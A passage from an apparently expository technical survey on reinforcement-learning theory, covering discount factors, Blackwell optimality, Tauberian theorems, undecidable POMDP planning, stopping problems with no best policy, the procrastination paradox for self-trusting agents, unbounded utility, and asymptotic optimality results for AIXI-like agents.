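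Whether a computer can handle these discount factors depends on the algorithm. For policy iteration, which improves a policy step by step, the standard bound on the number of iterations grows with 1/(1 − γ). The running time of linear programming depends instead on the number of digits needed to write down the problem, including γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik conclude that linear programming finds a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time. A designer who wants only the best average reward in an MDP with deterministic transitions can also use a γ much further from 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson, under which 1/(1 − γ) need not exceed 8Wn³ when the rewards are integers between −W and W. With n = 10 and W = 10, this bound is 80,000.

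*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Each reasoning problem ends after a limited number of steps and has a threshold below 1, so for any finite set of problems a designer can use a discount factor above the largest threshold. The resulting policy is still optimal without discounting, so discounting only breaks ties between policies with equal total reward, in favour of the one that earns it sooner.

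All these calculations assume that the designer knows the MDP exactly. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, study a learner that has to estimate it. In a simplified version of their example, one policy earns 3 on the first step and 2 on every later step, while another earns 0 and then 2 + θ. If θ is 0.001, the second policy is better once γ exceeds about 0.9997, and this threshold approaches 1 as θ shrinks. But if θ is exactly 0, the first policy is better at every discount factor, so the threshold above which the best policy stays the same drops from almost 1 to 0. The learner can't prove that θ is exactly 0 from any amount of noisy data.

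Boone and Tuynman nevertheless construct an algorithm whose probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero. It treats policies as tied if their estimated difference is below a tolerance, then compares them on the next term, such as the bias. The tolerance shrinks slowly enough that random errors eventually stay below it while real differences exceed it. The result requires that the learner can reach every state from every other, which rules out traps. The learner can stop after finitely many steps with a guarantee of any chosen confidence only if the MDP has a unique policy that satisfies the optimality equations for both gain and bias. In the example with θ = 0, the learner eventually recommends the right policy but can never stop with such a guarantee.

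### Growing older instead of more patient

Raising γ towards 1 changes the agent's preferences, whereas Hutter keeps the discount function fixed and lets the agent grow older. He compares the mean reward over steps 1 to m, as m grows, with the normalised discounted value from step k onwards, as k grows. His results concern a single bounded reward stream, which may come from any deterministic environment, and a discount function whose weights never increase.

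Hutter proves that if both limits exist, they are equal. Whether the existence of one guarantees that of the other depends on how fast the agent's horizon grows. He measures the horizon by Γₖ/γₖ, the remaining discount weight divided by the weight of the current step. This ratio is closely related to the effective horizon.

If the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age and the average reward converges, the discounted value also converges. When the average of a stream of 1s and 0s converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, runs of equal rewards must become short compared with the elapsed time. A horizon proportional to that time then covers many runs and averages them out.

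Geometric discounting fails this condition because its horizon is constant. In the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the average is 1/2, but with γ = 0.9 the normalised value alternates between 0.526 and 0.474. In the stream of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, …, the average is again 1/2, but the geometric value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 because the runs eventually become much longer than the agent's horizon. Under quadratic discounting, the value of this stream converges to 1/2.

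Conversely, if the effective horizon grows at most in proportion to the agent's age, a convergent discounted value guarantees that the average exists. This condition covers geometric and quadratic discounting but excludes the weights 1/(k ln² k), whose effective horizon grows roughly as the square of the agent's age. In the stream of doubling blocks, which has no average, the value under these weights converges to 1/2. The quadratic value doesn't converge there, because it is exactly 2/3 at the start of every block of 1s and 1/3 at the start of every block of 0s.

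Hutter also shows that neither growth condition can be weakened. For every non-increasing discount function that violates one of them, the corresponding implication fails for some reward stream. Quadratic discounting satisfies both conditions, so under it the average exists exactly when the discounted value converges. This equivalence is part of Hutter's argument for a horizon proportional to the agent's age. Under the usual geometric discounting, a high average reward does not imply that the discounted value settles, even in the long run.

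### Tauberian theorems

In 1914 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proved that, for any bounded stream of rewards, the mean reward converges as the number of steps grows if and only if the normalised discounted value from the first step converges as γ approaches 1. The two limits are then equal. Theorems in which the convergence of discounted averages implies the convergence of ordinary ones are called Tauberian, after Alfred Tauber.

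One direction follows from a formula that Oliu Barton and Vigeral (2010) use in *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control*. In discrete time, the discounted value is a weighted average of the running means, where the mean over the first n steps has weight (1 − γ)²nγⁿ⁻¹. This weight is largest near n = 1/(1 − γ), so as γ approaches 1, more of the weight falls on later means. If the running means converge, the discounted value therefore converges too.

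The formula also shows that discounting smooths out fluctuations. In the stream of doubling blocks, the running mean swings between 1/3 and 2/3, but as γ approaches 1, the discounted value from the first step swings only between about 0.497 and 0.503. As the theorem requires, it never converges, but in a numerical experiment it would appear to converge to 1/2.

The theorem concerns a fixed stream, but an agent may choose a different policy for each horizon and discount factor. For such agents in deterministic problems, Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin proved in 1992 that the best achievable mean over n steps converges uniformly exactly when the best discounted value does, and that the limits are equal. Uniform convergence means that, for any tolerance, a single horizon or discount factor brings the value that close to its limit from every starting state. With finitely many states, convergence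 from each state is enough to make it uniform.

Oliu Barton and Vigeral extend the result to continuous time. *On Uniform Tauberian Theorems for Dynamic Games* (2014) extends it to games between two players with opposite interests. *On an example for the Uniform Tauberian theorem in abstract control systems* (Khlopin, 2016) discusses an abstract version of the result. This version originally assumed that an agent may switch between feasible paths where they meet, but that assumption later had to be changed.

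### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, convergence need not be uniform, and different ways of taking the limit can then give different answers. Suppose an agent can save for as long as it likes, earning nothing. Once it starts to spend, it earns 1 per step for as many steps as it saved, and nothing after that. The state must record the amount saved, so there are infinitely many states.

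An agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps should save for 500 and spend for 500, for a mean reward of 1/2. The same split is best for any long horizon, so the best mean reward tends to 1/2 as the horizon grows. An agent that discounts by γ should save until a reward's weight has halved, which takes 69 steps for γ = 0.99 and 693 for γ = 0.999. Its normalised value is then about 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, which is also the limit as γ approaches 1. But every policy has an average reward of 0 over an infinite horizon, because the savings either run out or are never spent.

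No policy is Blackwell-optimal here, since the best time to start spending gets later as γ rises. The proof for finite MDPs fails here because there are infinitely many policies, so the discount factors at which one policy overtakes another can accumulate at 1.

*Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (2008) studies a stronger requirement that rules out such cases. A problem has a uniform value if, for any permitted error, one plan comes within that error of the best possible mean on every long enough horizon. The saving problem has none, because the mean under any fixed plan eventually falls to 0. If a problem has a uniform value, some plan also does nearly as well as possible for every discount factor close to 1, with the same limiting value, but such a plan can exist even when there is no uniform value.

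A general environment, in which every history counts as a new state, also has infinitely many states. The existence proof for finite MDPs therefore does not apply to AIXI and similar agents, and a best policy may not exist even for simpler criteria.

### Hidden states and undecidable planning

Infinity also arises in a finite partially observable MDP (POMDP), where the agent receives only a signal that may not identify the state. The agent can track the probability of each state, but these probabilities can take infinitely many values.

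For a fixed γ below 1, a planner can approximate the best value to any desired accuracy by cutting the problem off at the effective horizon and searching the finite tree of histories up to that point, although the search may take impossibly long in practice. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) reports a 1999 proof by Omid Madani and colleagues that no algorithm can always decide the exact question of whether some policy reaches a given value. The proof covers both discounted and average reward over an infinite horizon.

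*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that no algorithm can compute the best average reward to within a given error for all POMDPs, even if the agent receives no observations. If the agent may use only stationary policies, which choose each action from the latest observation alone, whether some policy reaches a given value is decidable but NP-complete.

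These proofs encode the halting problem as a planning problem. The halting problem asks whether a given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved it undecidable in 1936. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) gives a version in which the agent's actions are letters, and the environment checks at random whether they spell out a complete run of the program that ends in a halt. If the program halts, the agent can write out that run repeatedly, which raises its probability of acceptance above a fixed bound. If the program never halts, no such run exists, and the construction keeps every policy's probability of acceptance at or below the bound.

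After acceptance, the agent stays forever in a set of states that give a constant reward on every step. The average reward is then this constant multiplied by the probability of acceptance. A planner that could determine whether the best average reward exceeds the corresponding bound could also determine whether the program halts.

Whether some policy can reach a target with more than a given probability remains undecidable even when only policies with finite memory are allowed. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) explains that if any policy can exceed that probability, one with finite memory can too.

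Restricting the environment helps more. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) identifies a class of problems without observations, defined by a form of ergodicity, in which an algorithm can approximate the best long-run average reward to any precision. Computing the exact value remains undecidable even in this class.

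## Endless problems that have no best policy

An agent that does not discount can stop at any step n and receive a reward of 1 − 1/n. If it never stops, it receives nothing. Stopping at step 10 gives 0.9, and stopping at step 100 gives 0.99. Every stopping time is worse than the next one, so no policy is best. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* uses this example to show that a well-defined utility function can lack an optimal policy. Unlimited computing power would not help the agent find an optimal policy, because none exists.

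Randomising does not help either. An agent that stops with probability 0.01 at each step has an expected payoff of about 0.953. Any random choice of stopping time has an expected payoff below 1, so some fixed stopping time does better.

The philosopher John Pollock posed the same puzzle in 1983 by asking when we should drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves with age forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints his question.

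An agent that accepts a small loss can stop at step 1,000 and come within 0.001 of anything it could achieve. An agent that compares stopping now with stopping at the next step will wait for ever. The agent with a two-step window did the same when it faced almost the same offers, but its preferences changed over time, whereas here they never change.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) discusses several such puzzles. In one, called "Trumped", a man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven by spending a day in Hell, and after each day in Hell he may repeat the deal before collecting. Each repetition is a good bargain, but if he always accepts, he stays in Hell for ever. He would do better to bind himself in advance to accept exactly 1,000 times. That would get him out of Hell, but there is still no best policy, because committing to one more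 day is always better.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* treats such cases as one phenomenon, in which a sequence of ever better choices converges to a choice that is much worse than all of them. It also points out that agents in this position can be exploited, although their preferences have no obvious defect. Suppose an agent holds the right to stop at step 2, which is worth 1/2, and a trader keeps offering to postpone the stop by one more step in exchange for half of the added value. The agent gains from each trade, but if it accepts them all, it pays the trader a total of 1/4 and never stops.

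### Why a best policy usually exists

The standard argument that a best policy exists assumes that the agent has finitely many actions and finitely many possible percepts, where a percept is an observation together with its reward. It also assumes that the utility function is continuous, so the remote future matters little. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* relies on an argument of this kind, similar to one Lattimore and Hutter published in 2014.

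The finiteness premise makes the space of infinite histories compact, which here means that every infinite list of histories contains a sublist that converges to some history. Two histories are close if they agree for many steps from the start. Since only finitely many first steps are possible, infinitely many histories on the list share the same first step. Infinitely many of those also share a second step, and so on. The shared steps form an infinite history, and picking a later history from the list at each stage gives a sublist that converges to it. The same argument works for deterministic policies, because a policy picks one of finitely many actions after each finite history, and the finite histories can be numbered.

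Compactness also makes continuity uniform. For any error ε, there is one number n such that the first n steps fix the utility of every history to within ε. Otherwise, for every n there would be a history whose utility could still vary by more than ε after its first n steps. By compactness, some subsequence of these histories would converge, and continuity would fail at its limit.

Some sequence of policies has expected utilities that approach the least upper bound, the smallest number that no policy's expected utility exceeds. A subsequence converges to a policy π. Policies far enough along it agree with π on every history of up to n steps, so they produce the same probabilities as π for the first n steps, and their expected utilities differ from that of π by at most ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, π reaches the bound.

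In the stopping problem, the agent has only two actions, and the utility can depend on the actions alone, so the set of percepts can be finite too. The policies "stop at step n" converge to "never stop" as n grows, because they agree with it for longer and longer. Their values converge to 1, but never stopping has value 0. The utility function is discontinuous at the history of endless waiting, because even after a million waits the utility could still be 0 or almost 1.

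Even a one-step problem can lack a best choice when the other premise fails. For example, if an agent names any positive whole number n and receives a reward of 1 − 1/n, a larger number would always have given a higher reward.

Discounting restores continuity because, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, those after step n can change the discounted sum by at most the remaining discount weight, which goes to zero as n grows. A discount function with a finite sum therefore guarantees a best policy in every environment with finitely many actions and percepts. In the stopping problem with geometric discounting, waiting is worthwhile only while n² is less than 1/(1 − γ), so an agent with γ = 0.999 stops at step 32. As in the saving problem, no policy is Blackwell-optimal.

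Continuity is sufficient for a best policy but not necessary. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 otherwise. This utility is discontinuous at the history in which the agent waits forever, yet pressing immediately is optimal. An agent can still fail to press because of how it reasons about its own future.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study agents that treat their future selves as part of the environment. Such an agent can't assume that its later versions will choose well, and has to prove it. By default it presses the button. It waits only if it finds a proof that waiting is at least as good. If it waits, it faces exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same program. It can then reason as follows:

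1. If the agent waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later.
2. Whatever the successor can prove is true.
3. In both cases somebody presses the button, so waiting is as good as pressing now.

The agent now has the proof it needed, so it waits. Every successor finds the same proof and waits too, so none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after people who always plan to do a task later.

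The agent's error is to trust its successor's proofs. Both use the same formal theory, so this trust requires the theory to prove that its own theorems are true. It would then prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this strength can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. By Löb's theorem, if a theory can prove that a statement is true provided it is provable, it can prove the statement itself. A theory that can prove this for every statement can therefore prove that somebody will press the button, whether or not anybody does.

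An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, has no such trust, so its argument for waiting fails and it presses the button. But the same lack of trust stops it from approving harmless changes to its own program. Fallenstein and Soares discuss this difficulty as the Löbian obstacle. A repair has to let the agent trust its successors without letting it always leave the action to them.

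The simplest repair is to have each successor use a weaker theory than its predecessor. The theories start with ZFC, and each extension adds the axiom that everything the previous theory proves is true. An agent that uses the seventh extension can trust a successor that uses the sixth, but after seven such rewrites it has only ZFC left and can't justify another by this argument. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory, since a long-lived agent may need any number of rewrites.

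An endless sequence of theories, each proving the next one sound, would remove the limit. But Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that such theories have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. Such a theory might prove that somebody presses the button at some step, even though that step is one of the extra numbers, so no amount of waiting reaches it.

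Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* uses a weaker form of trust. Theory n is ordinary arithmetic plus one axiom stating that theory n + 1 is consistent unless n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, a mechanical check rules out the exception for any particular n, so each theory proves the next one consistent, and all of them are sound.

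The consistency of the successor's theory is enough to justify trusting its proofs of claims such as "the world is not destroyed at any time", if a computer can check each time separately. If such a claim were false, the theory could verify a counterexample by calculation, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved the claim. No finite period of waiting can refute "somebody presses the button at some time", so this argument does not apply to it, and the repaired agent has no justification for trusting its successor about the button.

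Fallenstein and Soares show that discounting puts other goals in the checkable form. To compare an action with the default, the agent cuts off both reward sums at finite times and credits the action with all the discount weight after its cut-off. The action is at least as good as the default if its total is at least as large for every pair of cut-off times. When the rewards and weights are computable fractions, each comparison is a finite calculation. Discounting also removes the reason to wait, since with γ = 0.9 a press at the next step is worth 0.9 times as much as a press now.

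Another resolution changes what the agent assumes about its own future. In *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, a sender transmits a bit over an unreliable channel unless it believes that the receiver would eventually learn the bit anyway. If the sender assumes that an action it skips now will never happen, each transmission seems necessary, so it transmits in every round. This prevents procrastination, but the assumption is false for an agent that would act later.

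Replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough to avoid the paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1, and may do anything otherwise. The oracle must give probability 1 to a later press at every stage, since any lower number would force an agent to press. But then no agent has to press, and the oracle's answers are consistent even if the button is never pressed.

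In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to modify itself, without running into Löb's theorem. They find one of their results unsatisfying because its agent chooses its whole policy at once and so never has to trust its later decisions. Another result lets the agent choose action by action, but assumes that its choices at different times never need coordination. The result relies heavily on this assumption, since in the button problem each agent's best choice depends on what the later ones do.

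The paradox disappears if there is a known last step, because the agent at that step has no successor and presses the button. One reader in the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* therefore doubts that the paradox matters for real systems. The reply is that people immediately see that somebody has to press the button, even in the infinite case, so a formal model of good reasoning should capture this too. It is fair to require this of a theory meant to justify trust between successive agents, but that does not make endless deferral likely in practice.

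### Utility without a ceiling

Bounded rewards and a discount function keep an agent's utility within limits. Without such limits, expected utility may not exist. Suppose an agent considers environments numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives environment n the prior weight 1/2ⁿ. The table shows the weight multiplied by the utility for three ways utility might grow with n.

| Environment | Prior weight | Utility 1.5ⁿ | Utility 2ⁿ | Utility (−2)ⁿ |
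|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.42 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum over all n | 1 | 3 | infinite | undefined |

Suppose environment n has probability 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. If one policy yields utility 2ⁿ in environment n and another yields twice as much in every environment, both have infinite expected utility, so the agent cannot prefer the better one. If a policy instead yields (−2)ⁿ, the running total of its expected utility alternates between −1 and 0 and does not converge.

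A prior that falls more steeply would make these particular sums converge. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that this remedy fails when the agent considers all computable environments and its prior stays above some positive computable function. In this setting, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

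de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the argument to agents that interact with an environment repeatedly. He lists all programs and takes the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. This number exceeds every computable function of n infinitely often. For each record-setting program he constructs an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, then delivers percepts worth at least the program's output. The prior weights shrink at most as fast as some computable function allows, so infinitely many of these environments have a weight times utility of at least 1.

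Expected utility is therefore infinite or undefined for every policy if utility is unbounded above, and undefined if utility is also unbounded below. Further observations don't help, because the constructed environments are consistent with all of them. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI with bounded rewards and a summable discount function, because its utility is bounded.

De Blanc's setting allows infinitely many percepts. With finitely many, compactness implies that every continuous utility function is bounded, so an unbounded one must be discontinuous somewhere. An example is a prize of n for stopping at step n and 0 for never stopping. A discontinuous utility function can still be bounded, as in the original stopping problem, where payoffs never exceed 1 but there is no best policy.

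De Blanc considers a bounded utility function the simplest way to avoid the problem. The theorem also would not apply if the agent ruled out some computable environments or cared about things that its percepts do not determine. Some uncomputable utility functions avoid the problem too. For example, the length of the shortest program that generates the percept sequence is unbounded, but its expected value is finite for every policy.

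### Should utility be bounded?

*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises an argument by the economist Robert Aumann that does not depend on computability. If utility is unbounded, then however small the chance of winning a gamble, some prize would make the gamble better than a long and happy life. Suppose the long life has utility 100 and losing the gamble has utility 0. A one-in-a-billion chance at a prize worth 200 billion then has an expected utility of 200, so the agent should give up the long life for it. The paper replies that the argument fails if utility can be infinite, since a long and happy life might have infinite utility, which no finite prize could outweigh.

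Another argument concerns Dutch books, sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. *Trust in Bayes* reports Vann McGee's argument that a bookmaker can construct one against any agent with unbounded utility. Arntzenius and colleagues respond that Dutch book arguments fail when they involve infinitely many decisions, and conclude that reasonable utility functions may be unbounded. The stopping problem supports their objection, because the trader there drains an agent whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Agents with bounded utility can therefore also be vulnerable to infinitely many trades.

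A ceiling on utility can make an agent too cautious. Suppose utility cannot exceed 1 and an agent is already sure of getting 0.999. It will refuse any gamble with a 0.2 per cent chance of ending with utility 0, no matter how large the prize, because the gamble is worth at most 0.998. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call agents that are too cautious in this way timid and those that chase tiny chances of enormous gains reckless. They consider giving up transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but are not inclined to do so. The case for a ceiling is still strong for an agent like AIXI, which may be unable to rank its policies without one.

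### Histories that may end

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* generalises AIXI to allow any continuous utility function over histories. These histories may end, because some programs in AIXI's class of environments stop producing percepts and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. As a result, the probabilities of a history's possible continuations may add up to less than the probability of the history itself. If a history has probability 0.5 and its only two continuations have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, the remaining 0.1 is assigned to neither.

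On one reading, the missing 0.1 is the probability that the interaction ends there, as if the agent had died. The designer must then assign utilities to finite histories as well as endless ones. With discounted rewards, the natural choice is to count the rewards received so far, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 at every later step. This can make death attractive, because if all rewards are negative, an agent can avoid further losses by ending the interaction early.

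The other reading treats the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. It evaluates a policy under the least favourable distribution in the set. The Choquet integral, a form of expected value for non-additive probabilities, computes this worst-case value.

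If rewards are never negative and can be 0, both readings give the same value, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. They can give different values when rewards are always positive. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With discount weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1. Under the death reading, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1. Under the ignorance reading, the worst possible continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and the agent prefers action 2.

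The ignorance reading has a computational advantage. If programs can approximate both the utility function and the environment from below, then a program can also approximate the optimal value from below. Under the death reading, this generally fails when rewards can be negative. But neither reading has decisive support. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds no strong reason to think that missing probability matches a real chance of death, and concedes that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

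Under the death reading, the argument that a best policy exists requires utility to be continuous across finite and endless histories: a history that ends late enough must be worth almost as much as the endless history it matched until then. In the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a participant asks whether there is any t for which a wonderful civilisation that dies after t steps would be almost as good as one that lasts for ever. Anyone who answers no for every t has a discontinuous utility function, so compactness no longer guarantees a best policy.

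## Asymptotic optimality and the agents that cannot have it

With bounded, discounted rewards and finitely many actions and percepts, every known environment has a best policy. An agent that does not know its environment cannot follow that policy from the start, because it must first learn what its actions do. Theorists therefore use a weaker standard, calling an agent asymptotically optimal if its losses vanish in the long run in every environment of a given class.

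Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments. They also prove that no computable deterministic agent can be even weakly asymptotically optimal for this class.

### Four versions of the property

Let hₜ be the history that the agent has produced before step t, V*(hₜ) the optimal value from that history, and V(hₜ) the value of the agent's own policy from it. The gap

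dₜ = V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ)

lies between 0 and 1. Leike lists four senses in which it can vanish.

| Asymptotic optimality | Condition, for every environment in the class |
|---|---|
| Strong | dₜ → 0 with probability 1 |
| In mean | the expected value of dₜ → 0 |
| In probability | for every ε > 0, the probability that dₜ > ε → 0 |
| Weak | (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₜ)/t → 0 with probability 1 |

The versions in mean and in probability are equivalent because the gap is bounded. If the gap exceeds 0.01 with probability 0.02, its expected value is at most 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. Conversely, if the expected gap is 0.0001, the probability that the gap exceeds 0.01 is at most 0.01.

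Strong optimality implies all the others. Weak optimality and optimality in mean do not imply each other, as the earlier schedules of mistakes showed. If neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, only one gap is possible at each step, so optimality in mean is the same as strong optimality.

Lattimore and Hutter admit that the weak version looks somewhat arbitrary. A stricter definition could, for example, allow only about log n serious errors in n steps. They chose the most lenient definition of this kind that still makes sense, so their impossibility results also apply to stricter ones.

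The optimal value depends on the agent's own history, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal under all four versions. Suppose the first action opens one of two doors, with no way back. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and the right door to a reward of 0. In the other, the doors are swapped. An agent that always opens the left door has a gap of zero from step 2 onwards in both environments, so it is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, although it never earns anything in the second environment.

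Regret compares the agent with the policy that was best from the start. For this agent in the second environment, it grows by 1 per step. An agent that picks a door at random has an expected regret of half the number of steps in both environments. No agent can keep its average regret per step near zero in both, because the choice is final and the agent must make it without any information. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) therefore calls asymptotic optimality a much weaker property than having regret that grows more slowly than time.

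### A reward behind a run of bad actions

Lattimore and Hutter use two environments to show that no deterministic agent is strongly optimal. Both have two actions, up and down. In the plain environment, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0, so the optimal value is 1/2.

An unbroken run of down actions is long once it covers more than a quarter of the discount weight that remained when it began. With γ = 0.9, a run becomes long at its third step, because the first three steps carry 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271 of the weight; with γ = 0.99, it takes 29 steps. At the start of a long run in the plain environment, the agent's value is below 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, so the gap is more than 1/8. A strongly optimal agent can have a gap that large only finitely often, so after some step T it never makes a long run again.

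The second environment is identical up to step T. After that, up still gives a reward of 1/2 and down still gives 0, until the agent makes a long run that begins at T or later. The action that makes the run long gives a reward of 1, and so does every down action after it.

The agent receives the same rewards in both environments, so it takes the same actions in both. It never makes a long run after T and never finds the reward of 1, so its value is at most 1/2. A policy that takes only down actions from any step after T gives up at most a quarter of the remaining weight before the reward of 1 begins, so its value is at least 3/4. The gap between the two values is at least 1/4 at every step from T onwards. With γ = 0.9, the down-only policy earns nothing for two steps and then 1 at every later step, so its value is 0.81 and the gap is at least 0.31.

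Because the gap never falls below 1/4, its average does not go to zero, so an agent that is strongly optimal in the plain environment is not even weakly optimal in the second one. To do well in both, it would have to keep making long runs in the plain environment, where each run is a mistake.

The proof also covers uncomputable agents, because the step T is a fixed number and some program contains it, even if nobody can work it out from the agent's policy. The discount function must be computable, since the second environment has to determine when a run becomes long. Lattimore and Hutter think some uncomputable discount functions probably allow strongly optimal agents, but expect such functions to be too strange to be useful.

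Leike stresses that the result holds only for deterministic policies. A randomised agent can let the probability of a long run shrink towards zero without reaching it. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes a randomised agent that is strongly optimal.

Leike concludes more generally that an agent has to explore infinitely often, each time for a whole effective horizon. His example is a class with one environment where an unattractive path never leads anywhere, and infinitely many others where the same path opens at step 1, 2, 3 and so on. An agent that follows the path to its end at step 1,000 and finds nothing has ruled out every opening up to that step, but none of the later ones.

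### Paying for whatever the agent does not do

Any computable deterministic agent fails in a much simpler environment. At each step, the environment runs the agent's program on the history so far to find the agent's next action. It gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent therefore always gets 0, while a policy that always takes a different action from the agent's gets 1 at every step. The gap between their normalized values is 1 at every step under every discount function, so the agent is not even weakly asymptotically optimal.

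The environment is computable because the agent is. The argument does not apply to an uncomputable agent, since an environment that predicted it in this way would fall outside the class. But the agent need not be far from computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a weakly optimal agent that is limit-computable, which means that a program can keep revising its guess at the agent's next action and eventually settle on the right one, though there is no general way to tell when it has settled.

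Lattimore and Hutter offer several reasons not to worry much about this result. The environment that defeats an agent is about as complex as the agent and, unlike most of the world, works entirely against it. They see a danger if the environment contains another learning agent, because each could need to keep becoming more complex than the other. They also point out that smaller classes of environments can be easier. For finite MDPs with deterministic transitions and rational rewards, a program with access to random numbers is weakly optimal.

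They leave open whether random numbers would also help in the full class, but consider it unlikely. A small change to their environment supports this view, at least for agents whose action probabilities a program can calculate from the history to any precision. The changed environment estimates the probability of each of two actions to within 0.1 and gives reward 1 for the action with the lower estimate. The agent then takes the rewarded action with probability at most 0.6 at every step, so its value is at most 0.6. A policy that always takes the rewarded action has value 1, so the gap never falls below 0.4.

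### Horizons that grow as fast as the agent ages

Under quadratic discounting, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent, computable or not, is weakly optimal. Their proof again uses a plain environment and a second one with a hidden reward. In the plain environment, up pays 1/2 and down pays 1/4. The proof uses a run of t consecutive down actions starting at step t. The total discount weight is 1/t from step t onwards and 1/(2t) from step 2t onwards, so the run covers half of the remaining weight.

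Suppose a weakly optimal agent makes infinitely many of these runs in the plain environment. At any step s in the first half of a run, between t and 1.5t, the rest of the run has a share of 1 − s/(2t) of the remaining weight, which is at least 1/4. Each down action reduces the reward by 1/4, so the gap at these steps is at least 1/16. These steps make up about a quarter of all steps before 2t, so the average gap at the end of the run is at least 1/64. With infinitely many runs, the average gap would not go to zero, as weak optimality requires. A weakly optimal agent therefore makes no such runs after some step T.

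In the second environment, a run of this kind that begins at T or later unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down action. The agent never completes one, so its value stays at or below 1/2. A policy that takes only down actions from step t earns 1/4 on half of the remaining weight and 1 on the other half, for a value of 5/8. The gap is at least 1/8 at every step from T onwards, so the average gap does not go to zero either.

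Both impossibility proofs with a hidden reward use two environments that the agent cannot tell apart, given how it behaves. In the first, a certain kind of test is a waste, so a sufficiently good agent must eventually stop making it. The second matches the first along the agent's history but rewards the test that the agent has stopped making. The proof for computable agents needs only one environment, because the agent's actions can be predicted directly.

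Quadratic discounting is worse than geometric discounting here because it requires such long tests. If an agent with γ = 0.999 tests for its whole effective horizon of 4,603 steps once in every doubling of its age, it spends at most 184,120 of its first 1.1 trillion steps on tests, and the share keeps falling. Under quadratic discounting, a test that begins at step t lasts until step 2t. However rarely the agent runs such a test, it has spent half its life on that test by the time the test ends.

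Leike reports a theorem from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis that no deterministic agent can be weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments unless its effective horizon becomes negligible compared with its age. This is an objection to Hutter's proposal that an agent's horizon should grow in proportion to its age. Removing the discount function does not solve the problem. Lattimore and Hutter consider undiscounted agents in environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and find that all their impossibility results still hold, while their existence result for geometric discounting does not.

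### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI is uncomputable and can use geometric discounting, so these results leave open whether it is weakly optimal. Hutter had conjectured that it is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments, including stochastic ones, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls it universally optimal. Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can be suboptimal, and extended the result to every prior fixed in advance.

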